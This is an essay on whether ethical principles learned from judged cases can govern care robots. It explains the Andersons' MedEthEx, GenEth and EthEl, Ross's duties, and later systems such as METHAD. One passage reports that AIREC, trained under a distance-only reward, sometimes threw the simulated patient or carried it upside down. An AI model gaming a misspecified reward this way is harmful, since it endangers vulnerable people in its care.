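# Can ethical principles learned from cases be trusted to govern robots that care for vulnerable people?

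## The medication robot and the terms of the question

Machine ethics is a field of research that tries to give machines ethical principles to act on, so that good behaviour no longer depends only on the people who use them. *Robot Be Good*, a 2010 article in Scientific American by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, describes one of the field's early demonstrations. A small humanoid robot, a Nao made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, walks up to a patient when a dose is due, brings the medicine and talks to the patient in ordinary language. The Andersons assume the patient is a competent adult, which roughly means one able to make this decision. If the patient refuses the medicine, the robot can accept the refusal, remind the patient again later, or email an overseer, usually a doctor.

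The overseer first tells the robot when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, the most good the medicine could do, and how long before the chance of that good is lost. The robot uses this information to work out how well each option meets three duties: preventing the harm of a missed dose, making sure the patient gets the medicine's benefit, and respecting the patient's autonomy, the right to decide for oneself. The results change as time passes. Reminding the patient too often or emailing the doctor too soon counts against autonomy. If missing the medicine would do little harm and lose the patient little benefit, the robot may never email the doctor.

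The robot decides whether to challenge a patient's refusal by applying a learned principle, a general rule that a computer inferred from cases already judged right or wrong and that the Andersons then wrote into the robot's program. Under this principle, the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would badly neglect the patient's welfare. The Andersons had a larger system in mind, an eldercare robot called EthEl that would make rounds in a care home and apply a more complicated principle to a wider range of tasks.

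One pill is a small matter, but it raises the question of whether anyone should rely on a principle obtained this way when a robot cares for people who are old, ill or disabled, and who may find it hard to argue with the machine or get away from it.

### Where the three duties come from

The idea of duties that compete with one another comes mainly from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) rejected both Kant's view that some duties admit no exceptions and the view that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. He argued that someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise to prevent a serious accident. The promise still counts for something, though, and the person owes the friend some amends. Ross called this a prima facie duty, meaning one that holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in the case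 at hand. The Latin means "at first sight", and Ross apologised for the term because it suggests a first impression that might turn out false, whereas he meant a real feature of the situation.

Ross's list, which he did not claim to be complete, covers keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning favours, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not injuring others. It does not include respect for a patient's autonomy, which the Andersons took from medical ethics. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, published by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress in 1979, popularised four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good) and justice. McCormick explains in *Principles of Bioethics* that none of the four routinely overrides another. Each holds prima facie, so clinicians have to weigh them in each case. The Andersons used three and left out justice,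 which has little bearing on a single patient's medication.

In McCormick's account, nonmaleficence is carers' duty not to cause injury, while preventing harm belongs to beneficence. The Andersons treat preventing harm as a separate duty and call it nonmaleficence. The difference matters because Ross thought the duty not to injure was more binding than the duty to help. When a patient skips a heart pill, the illness causes the harm, and a robot that accepted the refusal has at most failed to prevent it, although McCormick counts some omissions as injuries, which makes the distinction less clear. Whether that failure deserves the extra weight of "do no harm" is a moral question that people begin to answer when they draw up the list of duties.

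### The missing procedure

Ross offered only rough guidance for settling conflicts between duties. He held that not injuring people comes before helping them, and that promises and debts weigh heavily. Beyond that, he saw no general rules for comparing how strongly two duties bind. Suppose keeping a promise would bring one person 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would bring someone else 1,001. Ross thought the promise should be kept, though a much greater disparity might justify breaking it. He did not say how much greater, which a programmer would need to know.

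He quoted Aristotle, "The decision rests with perception," instead of giving a rule. He compared the decision to judging a poem, since nobody concludes that a poem is beautiful by reasoning from its particular merits and faults. He conceded that this sense of one's duty is highly fallible, but held that we have no other guide.

Many philosophers found this unsatisfying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) relates John Rawls's complaint that a theory with several principles and no reasonable criteria for weighing them is only "half a conception". Ross's partial answer was that his rivals do no better. A philosopher who tells us to produce the most good must still choose between, say, knowledge and pleasure, and can only rely on an opinion about which is greater.

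The gap carried over into medical ethics. Beauchamp and Childress use "specification", which adds content to a general principle, and "balancing", which decides the relative weight of conflicting principles. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that both steps depend on some account of what is good and bad for human beings, which the four principles don't provide. McCormick reports a similar objection from the philosopher Bernard Gert and his colleagues, that there is no agreed method for resolving a conflict between two principles. A doctor can use judgement at the bedside to resolve such a conflict, but a program must include some way to do it.

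In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson grant that Ross gave no decision principle and suggest that one could come from generalising over intuitions about the right answer in particular cases. Ross thought people come to know the general duties in a similar way, through particular acts, much as a child learns from matches and balls that two and two make four. But the Andersons would apply this method to the weights of the duties, where Ross believed there was no general truth to find.

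### Competence, vulnerability and override

A person is competent to make a decision, and so has the right to make it, if they can understand, weigh and communicate it. The law on mental capacity uses broadly similar tests. Competence depends on the decision, so the same man may be competent to refuse lunch but not to sell his house.

The Andersons separately define a fully autonomous decision as one that a person makes intentionally, with sufficient understanding of the illness and of the likely results of refusing treatment. The decision must also be free enough of outside pressure, such as from relatives or lack of money, and of inner impairment, such as pain, the effects of a drug or irrational fear. A competent woman might refuse a tablet because the last one made her sick, without knowing that the doctor has since changed the prescription. She has every right to refuse, but her refusal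 is not fully autonomous, and a carer who gives her the missing fact does her no wrong. The Andersons assume that the patient is competent, and none of the figures that the overseer enters into the Nao bears on her competence or on whether her refusal is fully autonomous.

A vulnerable person is more exposed than most to harm, or to the power of others, because of age, illness, disability or dependence on care. This does not mean that somebody else should decide for them, though people easily assume it does. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Henry Evans, left mute and quadriplegic by a stroke in 2002, went on to pioneer assistive robotics with Jane Evans. McCormick gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness in danger of dying from blood loss. Even a patient this vulnerable may refuse a transfusion on religious grounds once the physician has explained the consequences,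 and the physician should accept the refusal. But when an accident victim is too badly hurt to decide anything, doctors treat them at once, presuming that a reasonable person would want it.

An override is any act against a person's stated choice, and the word covers acts of very different gravity:

- *Pressing* is working on people to change their minds. Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video in which a reminder robot asks a woman to show it her empty pillbox and then lectures her on how important her medication is. If she is a competent adult, they write, this shows little respect for her autonomy.
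- *Reporting* is telling a third person, as the Nao does when it emails the doctor.
- *Withholding* is keeping back something the person has asked for. The Andersons imagine a robot in a care home that refuses one resident the television remote and hands it to another, on the ground that the first got to watch her show the day before.
- *Physically preventing* means blocking, holding or moving someone. The Nao does nothing of the sort.

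A first reminder doesn't override the patient's choice, because the patient hasn't made one yet. Repeating the reminder after a refusal puts pressure on the patient. The reasons for acting can also differ. The Nao emails the doctor for the patient's own good, whereas the robot with the remote acts out of fairness to someone else.

### The robots of 2026

The closest current counterpart to the Andersons' robot may be Robbie, which O'Brien (2026) describes in the Associated Press article *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*. Robbie is a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that Hello Robot sells for nearly $30,000. A University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting it in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire, with money from the National Institute on Aging. Robbie looks after Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia and a traumatic brain injury. It asks him whether he wants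 to exercise, yes or no, reminds him about meals and medicine, and prompts him to wash when he enters the bathroom. The typical Stretch 4 also has a gripper that can fetch a bottle of water and hold it while a person drinks through a straw.

His wife Brenda uses a motorised wheelchair and says that both of them have physical, cognitive and emotional disabilities. Although she is vulnerable herself, she found the robot by writing to a robotics professor, and she made the decision to use it. She can now leave her husband with Robbie while she goes out to play mahjong. The Andersons assume that the patient is competent, which can't safely be assumed of Brian, although a diagnosis of dementia doesn't settle whether he can make a decision about a particular pill at a particular time.

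Much of what robots do in care homes is lighter work. *How large is China’s companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes robots reciting poems, leading tai chi and playing Chinese chess with residents in Shenzhen. *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern* (Chen, 2026) reports that robots in a Wuzhen home bring residents their meals and medicines, and that a mobile shower system lets one carer bathe a bedridden person, a job that used to take two. Both reports come from Chinese state media and are cheerful in tone. More intimate help is coming. APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes humanoids from a Shenzhen company that can help with toileting, bathing, feeding and dressing, and says that care homes are piloting similar products.

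Lifting people is harder. At a retirement community in Beijing in the summer of 2026, a two-armed robot lifted a person from a mock care bed into a chair. The robot is still a prototype and can lift up to 90 kilograms, according to 北京日报's *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活* (2026), a Beijing newspaper report. In November, Miller and colleagues reported that their humanoid AIREC had moved a 15-kilogram medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair with nobody intervening, though some attempts failed. Earlier Japanese robots had carried real people, but a caregiver lifted the legs or made adjustments. Each of AIREC's shoulder motors delivers 220 newton-metres of torque, but would need about 375 to hold a 50-kilogram adult.

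Stronger motors exist, and Miller and colleagues regard safety as the more fundamental obstacle. AIREC learned its movements in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In a comparison version, the reward for carrying depended only on the simulated patient's distance from the wheelchair, and the robot sometimes threw the patient or carried the body upside down by the ankles. The full method prevented this, but a typical network of this kind still cannot be guaranteed to act safely when the situation changes slightly.

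A robot that can lift an adult out of bed could also keep that person in bed by force. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) identifies fall prevention as what older people need from these machines, and a robot meant to prevent falls will eventually encounter an unsteady person who insists on getting up.

None of these reports describes a language model deciding whether to press, report or withhold. AIREC replayed movements from its simulation training, and Robbie follows a programmed protocol posted on the couple's wall. Some of the machines that chat with residents probably use a language model to hold the conversation.

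### Four positions, and where they part

The Andersons would have a computer learn the principle from cases on which ethicists agree, and would not let a machine decide on its own where ethicists disagree. Other researchers would derive the rules by argument, from an ethical theory or from what people could justify to one another, and then program them in. Others would have the machine learn from human judgements in bulk, either from surveys and the web or through large models trained on text. Some would leave moral decisions to people, and the Andersons acknowledge that some contributors to their own volume are uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all.

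These positions differ on what would show, before a robot acts on a learned principle, that the principle is right for the people in its care. They also differ on whether a robot may ever override a competent person and, if so, by which of the four means. The overseer, who sets the figures and receives the reports, may make mistakes or put convenience first, so somebody would have to check the overseer's decisions. Finally, the positions differ on whether the overseer, the manufacturer, the ethicists who judged the cases or nobody must answer for an override that turns out to be wrong.

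## Learning a principle from cases on which ethicists agree

The Andersons' first ethical program, JEREMY, did no learning. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how it follows Jeremy Bentham's theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure, after subtracting displeasure, for everyone it affects. The user enters how much pleasure or displeasure each person would feel, from 2 to −2, and how likely it is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies each person's two numbers and adds up the results, so a very likely great pleasure counts as 1.6. Most ethicists reject Bentham's theory because it could permit killing one person to save five. The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen therefore turned to Ross's competing duties. They kept the scoring and had a computer work out, from cases that people had already judged,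 which duty should take priority.

### Why the Andersons start from agreement

A program that learns from ethicists' answers can learn only from cases on which they agree. The Andersons don't think this is a serious limitation for robots. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) argue that it is easier to agree on how machines should behave towards people than on how people should behave towards each other. This is plausible, since a robot has no wishes or rights of its own to set against the patient's. Two sisters, by contrast, may disagree about which of them should give up work to look after their father, because each has her own career to consider.

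Anderson and Anderson add in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* that ethics looks more contentious than it is because people discuss the hard cases rather than the settled ones, much as the news reports disasters. They would keep autonomous machines out of any area where ethicists can't reach a consensus.

Anderson and Anderson (2014) also point out in *GenEth* that when a robot acts on a written principle, people can find the clause that led to the action and the judged cases behind that clause. A daughter could use these to find out why the robot emailed her mother's doctor. A statistical model trained on the same cases might act the same way, but she would have no written reason to read. Written principles also help when ethicists disagree, because they show whether the ethicists see different features in a case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh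 them differently.

In practice there was less evidence of consensus than the argument suggests. Anderson and Armen's team took the right answers for their medical program from a 1989 book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views they say reflect a general consensus. The program also dealt with refusal of treatment, an unusually settled question. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* that the law already gives patients with full decisional capacity the right to refuse treatment. That makes refusal a sensible place to start, but success there is little evidence of how often ethicists would agree on the rest of a care robot's work.

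### MedEthEx and its four training cases

The medical program, MedEthEx, gave advice and did not control a robot. It dealt with one dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health professional has recommended, and the professional must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Trying again is a form of pressing the patient, the mildest kind of override. Forcing treatment was never an option in MedEthEx.

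The program describes each action by three scores:

- *Nonmaleficence*, which here means preventing harm, runs from +2 (the action will probably prevent severe harm) to −2 (it will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented).
- *Beneficence* runs from +2 (the action will probably improve the patient's quality of life a great deal) to −2 (the other action would have done so).
- *Respect for autonomy* takes only three values. Trying again scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the professional believes that the decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if not.

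Accepting a refusal can therefore expose the patient to no harm, some harm or severe harm. It can deprive the patient of no benefit, some benefit or great benefit, and the refusal may or may not be fully autonomous. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, and the team trained MedEthEx on four of them.

In case 1, a man refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although without it an infection will probably kill him. His decision is fully autonomous, so the doctor should accept it. In case 2, a patient refuses a medicine because he has heard false rumours about it. His decision isn't fully autonomous, but the doctor should still accept it because the medicine would only ease some symptoms of a passing virus.

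In case 3, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer, so the doctor should try again to change his mind. In case 4, a patient with a large benign growth on his face refuses simple, safe surgery that could transform his life. He has resigned himself to living as an outcast, and his doctor believes the refusal is due to depression, so the doctor should try again here too.

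The table gives the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Right answer | Right minus wrong | Wrong minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | (+2, +2, −1) | (−2, −2, +2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) | (4, 4, −3) |
| 2. Rumour | (0, +1, −1) | (0, −1, +1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) | (0, 2, −2) |
| 3. Cancer | (+1, +1, −1) | (−1, −1, +1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) | (−2, −2, 2) |
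| 4. Facial growth | (0, +2, −1) | (0, −2, +1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) | (0, −4, 2) |

The numbers in the last two columns are duty differentials, which measure how much better or worse one action meets a duty than the other. For the cancer patient, trying again scores +1 for preventing harm and accepting scores −1, so the differential is 1 − (−1) = 2. The differential is also 2 for beneficence, and it is −1 − 1 = −2 for autonomy. Trying again, the right answer in this case, is therefore better for the patient's welfare and worse for his autonomy.

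### How the program finds its clauses

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that infers explicit logical rules from positive and negative examples. The four right answers are the positive examples. The team created the negative examples by swapping the two actions in each case, which reverses every sign.

The program looks for a set of clauses, each with three lower bounds, one for each duty. One action counts as ethically preferable to another if its differentials meet or exceed all three bounds of at least one clause. The search begins with the loosest clause, in which every bound is −4. No differential can be lower than that, so all eight examples satisfy the clause, including the negative ones it should exclude. The program then raises the bounds until no negative example satisfies the clause. If this also excludes some positive examples, the program adds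 another clause to cover them and raises its bounds in the same way.

Anderson and colleagues report these four clauses, where Δ stands for a duty differential:

1. Δnonmaleficence ≥ −4 and Δbeneficence ≥ −4 and Δautonomy ≥ 3
2. Δnonmaleficence ≥ −1 and Δbeneficence ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
3. Δnonmaleficence ≥ 1 and Δbeneficence ≥ −4 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
4. Δnonmaleficence ≥ −4 and Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

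A bound of −4 has no effect, and every other bound is just high enough to exclude at least one negative example. The four negative examples have autonomy differentials of −3, −2, 2 and 2, so clause 1 excludes them all with a single bound of 3 on autonomy. That bound would also exclude the rumour case, whose autonomy differential is only 2, so clause 2 combines three bounds instead. It requires at least −1 on nonmaleficence, which excludes (−2, −2, 2), and at least −3 on beneficence, which excludes (0, −4, 2). Its bound on autonomy excludes the other two.

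The cancer case gives (2, 2, −2) for trying again. This satisfies clause 3, since 2 is at least 1, 2 is at least −4, and −2 is at least −2. Accepting his refusal gives (−2, −2, 2), which satisfies no clause. It fails clause 1 on autonomy, clauses 2 and 3 on nonmaleficence, and clause 4 on beneficence. MedEthEx therefore advises the doctor to try again.

In ordinary language, the clauses mean that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. Otherwise the health worker should accept the refusal. The Andersons believe that nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in the ethicists' judgements. They also point out that it agrees with Ross, because it takes less harm than lost benefit to justify a challenge.

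### What four cases can settle

The clauses also give answers for the 14 cases outside MedEthEx's training set, and the Andersons report that the consensus of ethicists supports every answer. Twelve of the answers follow from the training cases by common sense. If the doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will probably die, the doctor should also accept one in the eight cases where less is at stake. If the doctor should accept a mistaken refusal when the patient loses a little relief by it, the doctor should also accept one when the patient loses nothing. And if the doctor should press the cancer patient, the doctor should also press in the three cases where the patient would lose more by a similar refusal.

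In the other two cases, the refusal isn't fully autonomous and exposes the patient to harm, but the treatment wouldn't improve the patient's quality of life. For example, a man might refuse a blood-pressure tablet because of a false rumour. The tablet wouldn't make him feel any better, but it might prevent a stroke. None of the training cases settles what to do about him. MedEthEx advises trying again to persuade him because clause 3 sets no real condition on beneficence. The clause lacks one because the learning program is designed to constrain as few duties as possible. A clause that also required some benefit would have fitted all eight examples just as well. The advice happened to match what ethicists think, but it came from the software's design rather than from an ethicist.

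*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes MedEthEx as giving each duty a weight and choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum. In fact, the Andersons rejected such weights as too crude, and no set of weights that gives autonomy a positive value fits the training cases. Let N, B and A be the weights on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3A to be greater than 4(N + B), and the cancer case requires N + B to be greater than A. Together they require 3A to be greater than 4A, which is impossible when A is positive.

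However, this result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 1.2, 0.75 and 1 would reproduce MedEthEx's advice in all 18 cases. The team's choice of +2 therefore determined which kinds of principle could fit the ethicists' judgements.

### GenEth and the search for missing distinctions

The designers of MedEthEx chose its duties and scales before training began. GenEth, which the Andersons published in 2014, starts without either and builds them up in dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions and enters a case by stating which features are ethically relevant, how strongly each is present or absent, and which action is right. GenEth infers a duty to maximise any feature present in the right action and a duty to minimise any feature present in the wrong one. It then computes differentials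 and raises lower bounds much as MedEthEx did.

GenEth's most useful addition is how it handles contradictions. Two cases with the same features to the same degrees can't have opposite answers. If the ethicist enters such a pair and stands by both answers, either the description omits a feature that only one of the cases has, or the scale is too coarse to show a difference of degree.

For example, suppose the ethicist scored accepting any refusal as +1 for autonomy, then added to the antibiotic case a second one, in which a man refuses the same drug because of a false rumour. The two cases would have identical scores, yet the doctor should accept the religious refusal and challenge the mistaken one. To remove the contradiction, the ethicist would have to distinguish fully autonomous refusals from others, the same distinction that MedEthEx's designers put in by hand.

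Anderson and Anderson demonstrate the method with a car that can take control from its driver. In their first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should not take control. Three features describe the case: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. A first clause with one bound, on autonomy, is enough to separate the right action from the wrong one. A case in which the driver weaves in and out of his lane for no visible reason then requires a second clause. A case in which the driver is speeding to a hospital adds two features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people, but the existing clauses give the right answer. A case with a bale of hay in the road and another vehicle close behind widens the scales for collision and harm from ±1 to ±2 and requires a third clause. After six cases, the principle has five clauses.

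The Andersons acknowledge that so few cases can't cover every situation an assisted-driving system would encounter. One of the five clauses favours any action that is clearly better at staying in lane, and another favours any that is clearly better at preventing imminent harm. If a driver leaves her lane to avoid a child, taking control satisfies the lane clause and leaving her alone satisfies the harm clause, so each action counts as preferable to the other. An ethicist could correct this by entering the case, and GenEth can suggest what type of case might refine a principle, but someone has to think of the specific case before a car encounters it.

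The Andersons chose inductive logic programming partly because ethicists agree on few cases, and statistical methods usually need many examples. They used GenEth in several domains, including medication reminders, and compared its answers with those of ethicists in what they call an Ethical Turing Test.

### EthEl's borrowed principle

Before GenEth, the Andersons had already moved from systems that give advice to one that acts, EthEl. Its prototype reminds patients to take their medicine and reports refusals. The Andersons reused the principle from MedEthEx instead of collecting new cases, reasoning that the same three duties were involved, and they treated "notify the overseer" as equivalent to "try again".

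As a missed dose becomes more dangerous, EthEl raises the scores for reminding or notifying and lowers the scores for doing nothing. Suppose that missing a tablet would do considerable harm (scored at 2) after eight hours, and that the harm builds up evenly. Suppose also that the tablet has no other benefit and that the refusal counts as less than fully autonomous. After two hours, notifying scores +0.5 for nonmaleficence and keeping quiet scores −0.5, a differential of 1. Just after that, clause 3 favours notifying and no clause favours keeping quiet. If the harm took a day to build up, the change would come after six hours.

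None of the four training cases settled what to do when a refusal risks harm but loses no benefit, as with many preventive medicines. This example relies on the part of clause 3 that covers that situation.

A more basic problem with the borrowing is that the ethicists had judged whether a professional should raise the matter again with the patient, not whether a machine should tell somebody else. A second conversation leaves the decision with the patient, whereas a report may bring in a person with power over the patient's care. In the Andersons' own later robot, warning a patient scores −1 for autonomy and notifying the overseer scores −2. That robot has a different principle and its own scale, but if notifying also scored −2 on MedEthEx's scale, accepting a refusal that isn't fully autonomous would beat notifying by 1 − (−2) = 3 on autonomy. That difference satisfies clause 1 whatever the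 harm, so EthEl would never notify anyone. A principle that looks sound for one action can give absurd results for another when a single score changes by one point.

The other gap is that the overseer's figures don't include the patient's reason for refusing, so EthEl can't distinguish the man with religious objections from the man who has heard a rumour. In MedEthEx, by contrast, a professional judges whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and clause 1 protects a fully autonomous decision even when the patient will probably die.

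In Anderson and Anderson's scenario for the larger version of EthEl, the robot reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he'll take it later, and the robot accepts this. A doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, so the robot returns and reminds him again. He ignores the reminder. The robot explains the problem, and when he still doesn't agree, it tells a nurse. Most readers would probably find this reasonable, although the scenario leaves open what the nurse does next.

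### Seven duties, six actions

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 set of slides by the Andersons and Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute, describes their prototype, a Nao robot that chooses among six actions. The robot has ten yes-or-no perceptions. Two record whether its battery is low and whether it is full. Three record whether a medicine reminder is due, whether the robot has given it, and whether the patient has refused the dose. The other five record whether the patient has stayed still for too long, is engaged with the robot, has had no interaction, has received a warning, and has ignored one. The robot uses these perceptions to score each action on each of seven duties, in a table called the action matrix. The learned principle then determines the best action, and other software carries it out.

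The slides give one complete matrix:

| Duty | Remind | Seek task | Charge | Engage | Warn | Notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimise harm to the patient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise good to the patient | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
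| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the principle selects "remind", the only action that honours a commitment, presumably the robot's commitment to give reminders on time. Compared with seeking a task, reminding scores 2 higher on commitments and 2 lower on the patient's good, so the principle must put the commitment first in this situation. Oddly, reminding scores −1 for the patient's good, the same as charging the battery. The robot reminds the patient because a reminder is due, and the medicine's possible benefit does not affect this choice.

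The list of perceptions covers more than EthEl's original inputs, since it includes the patient's company and movement as well as medicine. But its information about medicine is cruder, because "refused medication" is either true or false, and none of the ten perceptions records which medicine it is or how much harm missing it would do.

A principle for choosing among six actions must also meet stricter requirements than one for choosing between two. The Andersons want the principle to sort actions into ranks, with equally good actions sharing a rank. Lower bounds don't guarantee this. For example, three actions might be alike in benefit and autonomy but score 0, 1 and 2 for preventing harm. Under the MedEthEx clauses, the action scoring 1 ties with both of the others, yet the action scoring 2 beats the one scoring 0. This problem didn't arise in MedEthEx because it only ever compared two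 actions.

### Later systems that learn from judged cases

Meier and colleagues describe the Andersons' MedEthEx as pioneering, but note that its development stopped at an early prototype. Meanwhile, Ng and Kasneci (2026) report in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* that developers increasingly build large language models into social robots for conversation, planning and carrying out tasks. Some researchers have nevertheless continued to develop systems that learn rules or recommendations from judged cases.

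Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, use one teacher instead of the consensus of ethicists. Their imagined robot, Hal, works in a care home and asks a person, Robin, whenever it meets a new ethical question. Carla, a resident, asks Hal to fetch her some insulin that belongs to another resident, Dave. Robin points out that Dave may be diabetic and need it himself. The learning program receives six time-stamped examples of taking insulin from someone, three labelled unethical and three not. It finds facts that could explain the labels, builds a specific rule for each unethical example, and then merges these into the general rule that taking insulin from a person is unethical unless the robot knows that the person isn't diabetic.

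The rule is cautious, because the robot leaves the insulin alone when it is uncertain. But anyone who reads the rule can see that it omits how badly Carla needs the insulin and whether Dave has agreed to give it to her.

In the researchers' other example, Dave wants to go to the bar for a coffee during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Hal learns that helping a person go out is unethical if the person has tested positive. Later, Sara, who tested positive two days earlier but has no symptoms, asks for help getting to the gym. Hal withholds that help for the sake of the other residents and explains why.

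The refusal may be right, but it doesn't follow from the rule as printed. The rule requires the positive result and the outing to have the same time stamp. One of the training examples even labels an outing as acceptable at the time step after that person's positive result. To refuse Sara, the robot also needs to assume that a positive result remains valid for some days, and that assumption isn't in the examples. A reader can discover this because the rule is written out, which is an advantage of written rules. Dyoub and colleagues call the work ongoing and say that a shortage of training examples is one of their main difficulties.

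METHAD, the system that Meier and colleagues built at the Technical University of Munich, handles a much wider range of clinical dilemmas, including abortion, consent in children and the withdrawal of treatment. Users enter 20 items about a case, which cover the treatment's likely effect on the length and quality of the patient's life, the risks, the patient's capacity to decide, and how well any advance directive fits the situation. The researchers left out the principle of justice because countries and philosophers disagree too much about how to share medical resources.

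Meier and colleagues used a fuzzy cognitive map rather than inductive logic programming because they thought true-or-false rules were too rigid for clinical ethics and a full set of them would become long and convoluted. Their map is a small network of 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. Each node stands for something a person can name, such as the patient's age of majority or the principle of autonomy. A node adds up the weighted values that reach it and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. This repeats until the network settles, and the output ranges from 0, strongly against the treatment, to 1, strongly in favour. A genetic algorithm sets the weights by generating random guesses, keeping the best, and combining and altering them over many generations.

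The researchers trained METHAD on 69 cases from the medical ethics literature, plus altered versions of them. Where a source gave no preferred answer, the team's ethicists wrote down what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. The researchers then tested the network on cases they had kept out of its training. METHAD agreed with the human answers in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the new ones. Its average error on the scale from 0 to 1 was 0.11 on the training cases and 0.23 on the new ones. Getting about a quarter of new cases wrong would be far too many errors for a machine that acted on its own answers.

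METHAD did worst on the kind of case where MedEthEx was most secure. When fully competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment, such as a blood transfusion that conflicted with their religion, METHAD's support for treating them anyway was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In most of its training cases, large benefits and small risks favoured treatment. A competent patient's refusal had to override both, and a network that adds up weighted considerations has difficulty representing such a veto. MedEthEx represents it with a single bound in clause 1. The researchers reduced METHAD's error by adding more case variants in which autonomy was decisive, which they could do because they already knew the right answer.

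Meier and colleagues expect systems like theirs to support human judgement for the foreseeable future, not replace it. On the project page, *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues suggest training medical students as one use. The system attracted a good deal of discussion but little testing. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a systematic review of reasons for and against such tools, analysed 44 publications, most of which referred to METHAD or to the Patient Preference Predictor, a proposed tool for estimating what incapacitated patients would want. Only one of the 44 was based on empirical research.

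### Adding language models

Language models could help turn a description of a situation into features and scores, a task the Andersons left to people. *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)*, a 2025 report on a system of language-model agents for clinical ethics, criticises METHAD for missing the concrete details of a case and the stories that show how the patient and family see it. A language model can take in such details. But BAIA doesn't infer an explicit principle from judged cases, so it doesn't produce the kind of record the Andersons wanted.

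Other recent work keeps the explicit rules. With *Principles2Plan* (2025), a person and a language model together generate, refine and rank ethical rules for a particular situation. An automated planner then takes these rules into account when it works out a sequence of steps towards a goal. People can still inspect the rules, but the user sets their order of priority instead of a consensus of ethicists. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) has a similar aim but uses no language model in this role. Its agent recognises morally relevant facts, such as a person in the water, and derives obligations from rules that allow exceptions. When the agent can't meet two obligations at once, it follows a priority order.

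*Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) connects inductive logic programming directly to models that handle both images and text. The method is not specific to ethics, but it might eventually spare an ethicist from scoring every case by hand.

The closest recent counterpart to GenEth's task comes from law. *Legal Rule Induction* (2025) gave language models groups of similar Chinese court cases and asked for the rules that the cases had in common. Legal experts prepared the test set and identified principles that judges apply without stating them, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. The models of early 2025 struggled, but training them on such cases improved their results substantially. The paper warns that a model trained on these Chinese cases may lean towards Chinese law when applied to another legal system.

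## Deriving the rules by argument instead of learning them

MedEthEx, GenEth and their successors all start from someone's verdict on a case. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim, two ethicists at Carnegie Mellon University, propose deriving principles from what it means to act for a reason, without relying on how any particular case strikes an ethicist. They write that nobody has done more for machine ethics than the Andersons, and they agree with them that a robot should act on principles.

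### The quarrel over ethicists' intuitions

Hooker and Kim point out that an intuition is not an argument, and experiments have found that morally irrelevant features of a situation sway people's intuitions. The Andersons rely on ethicists because they think expertise comes from thinking long and deeply about ethics. Hooker and Kim answer that ethicists' intuitions do not differ significantly from anyone else's.

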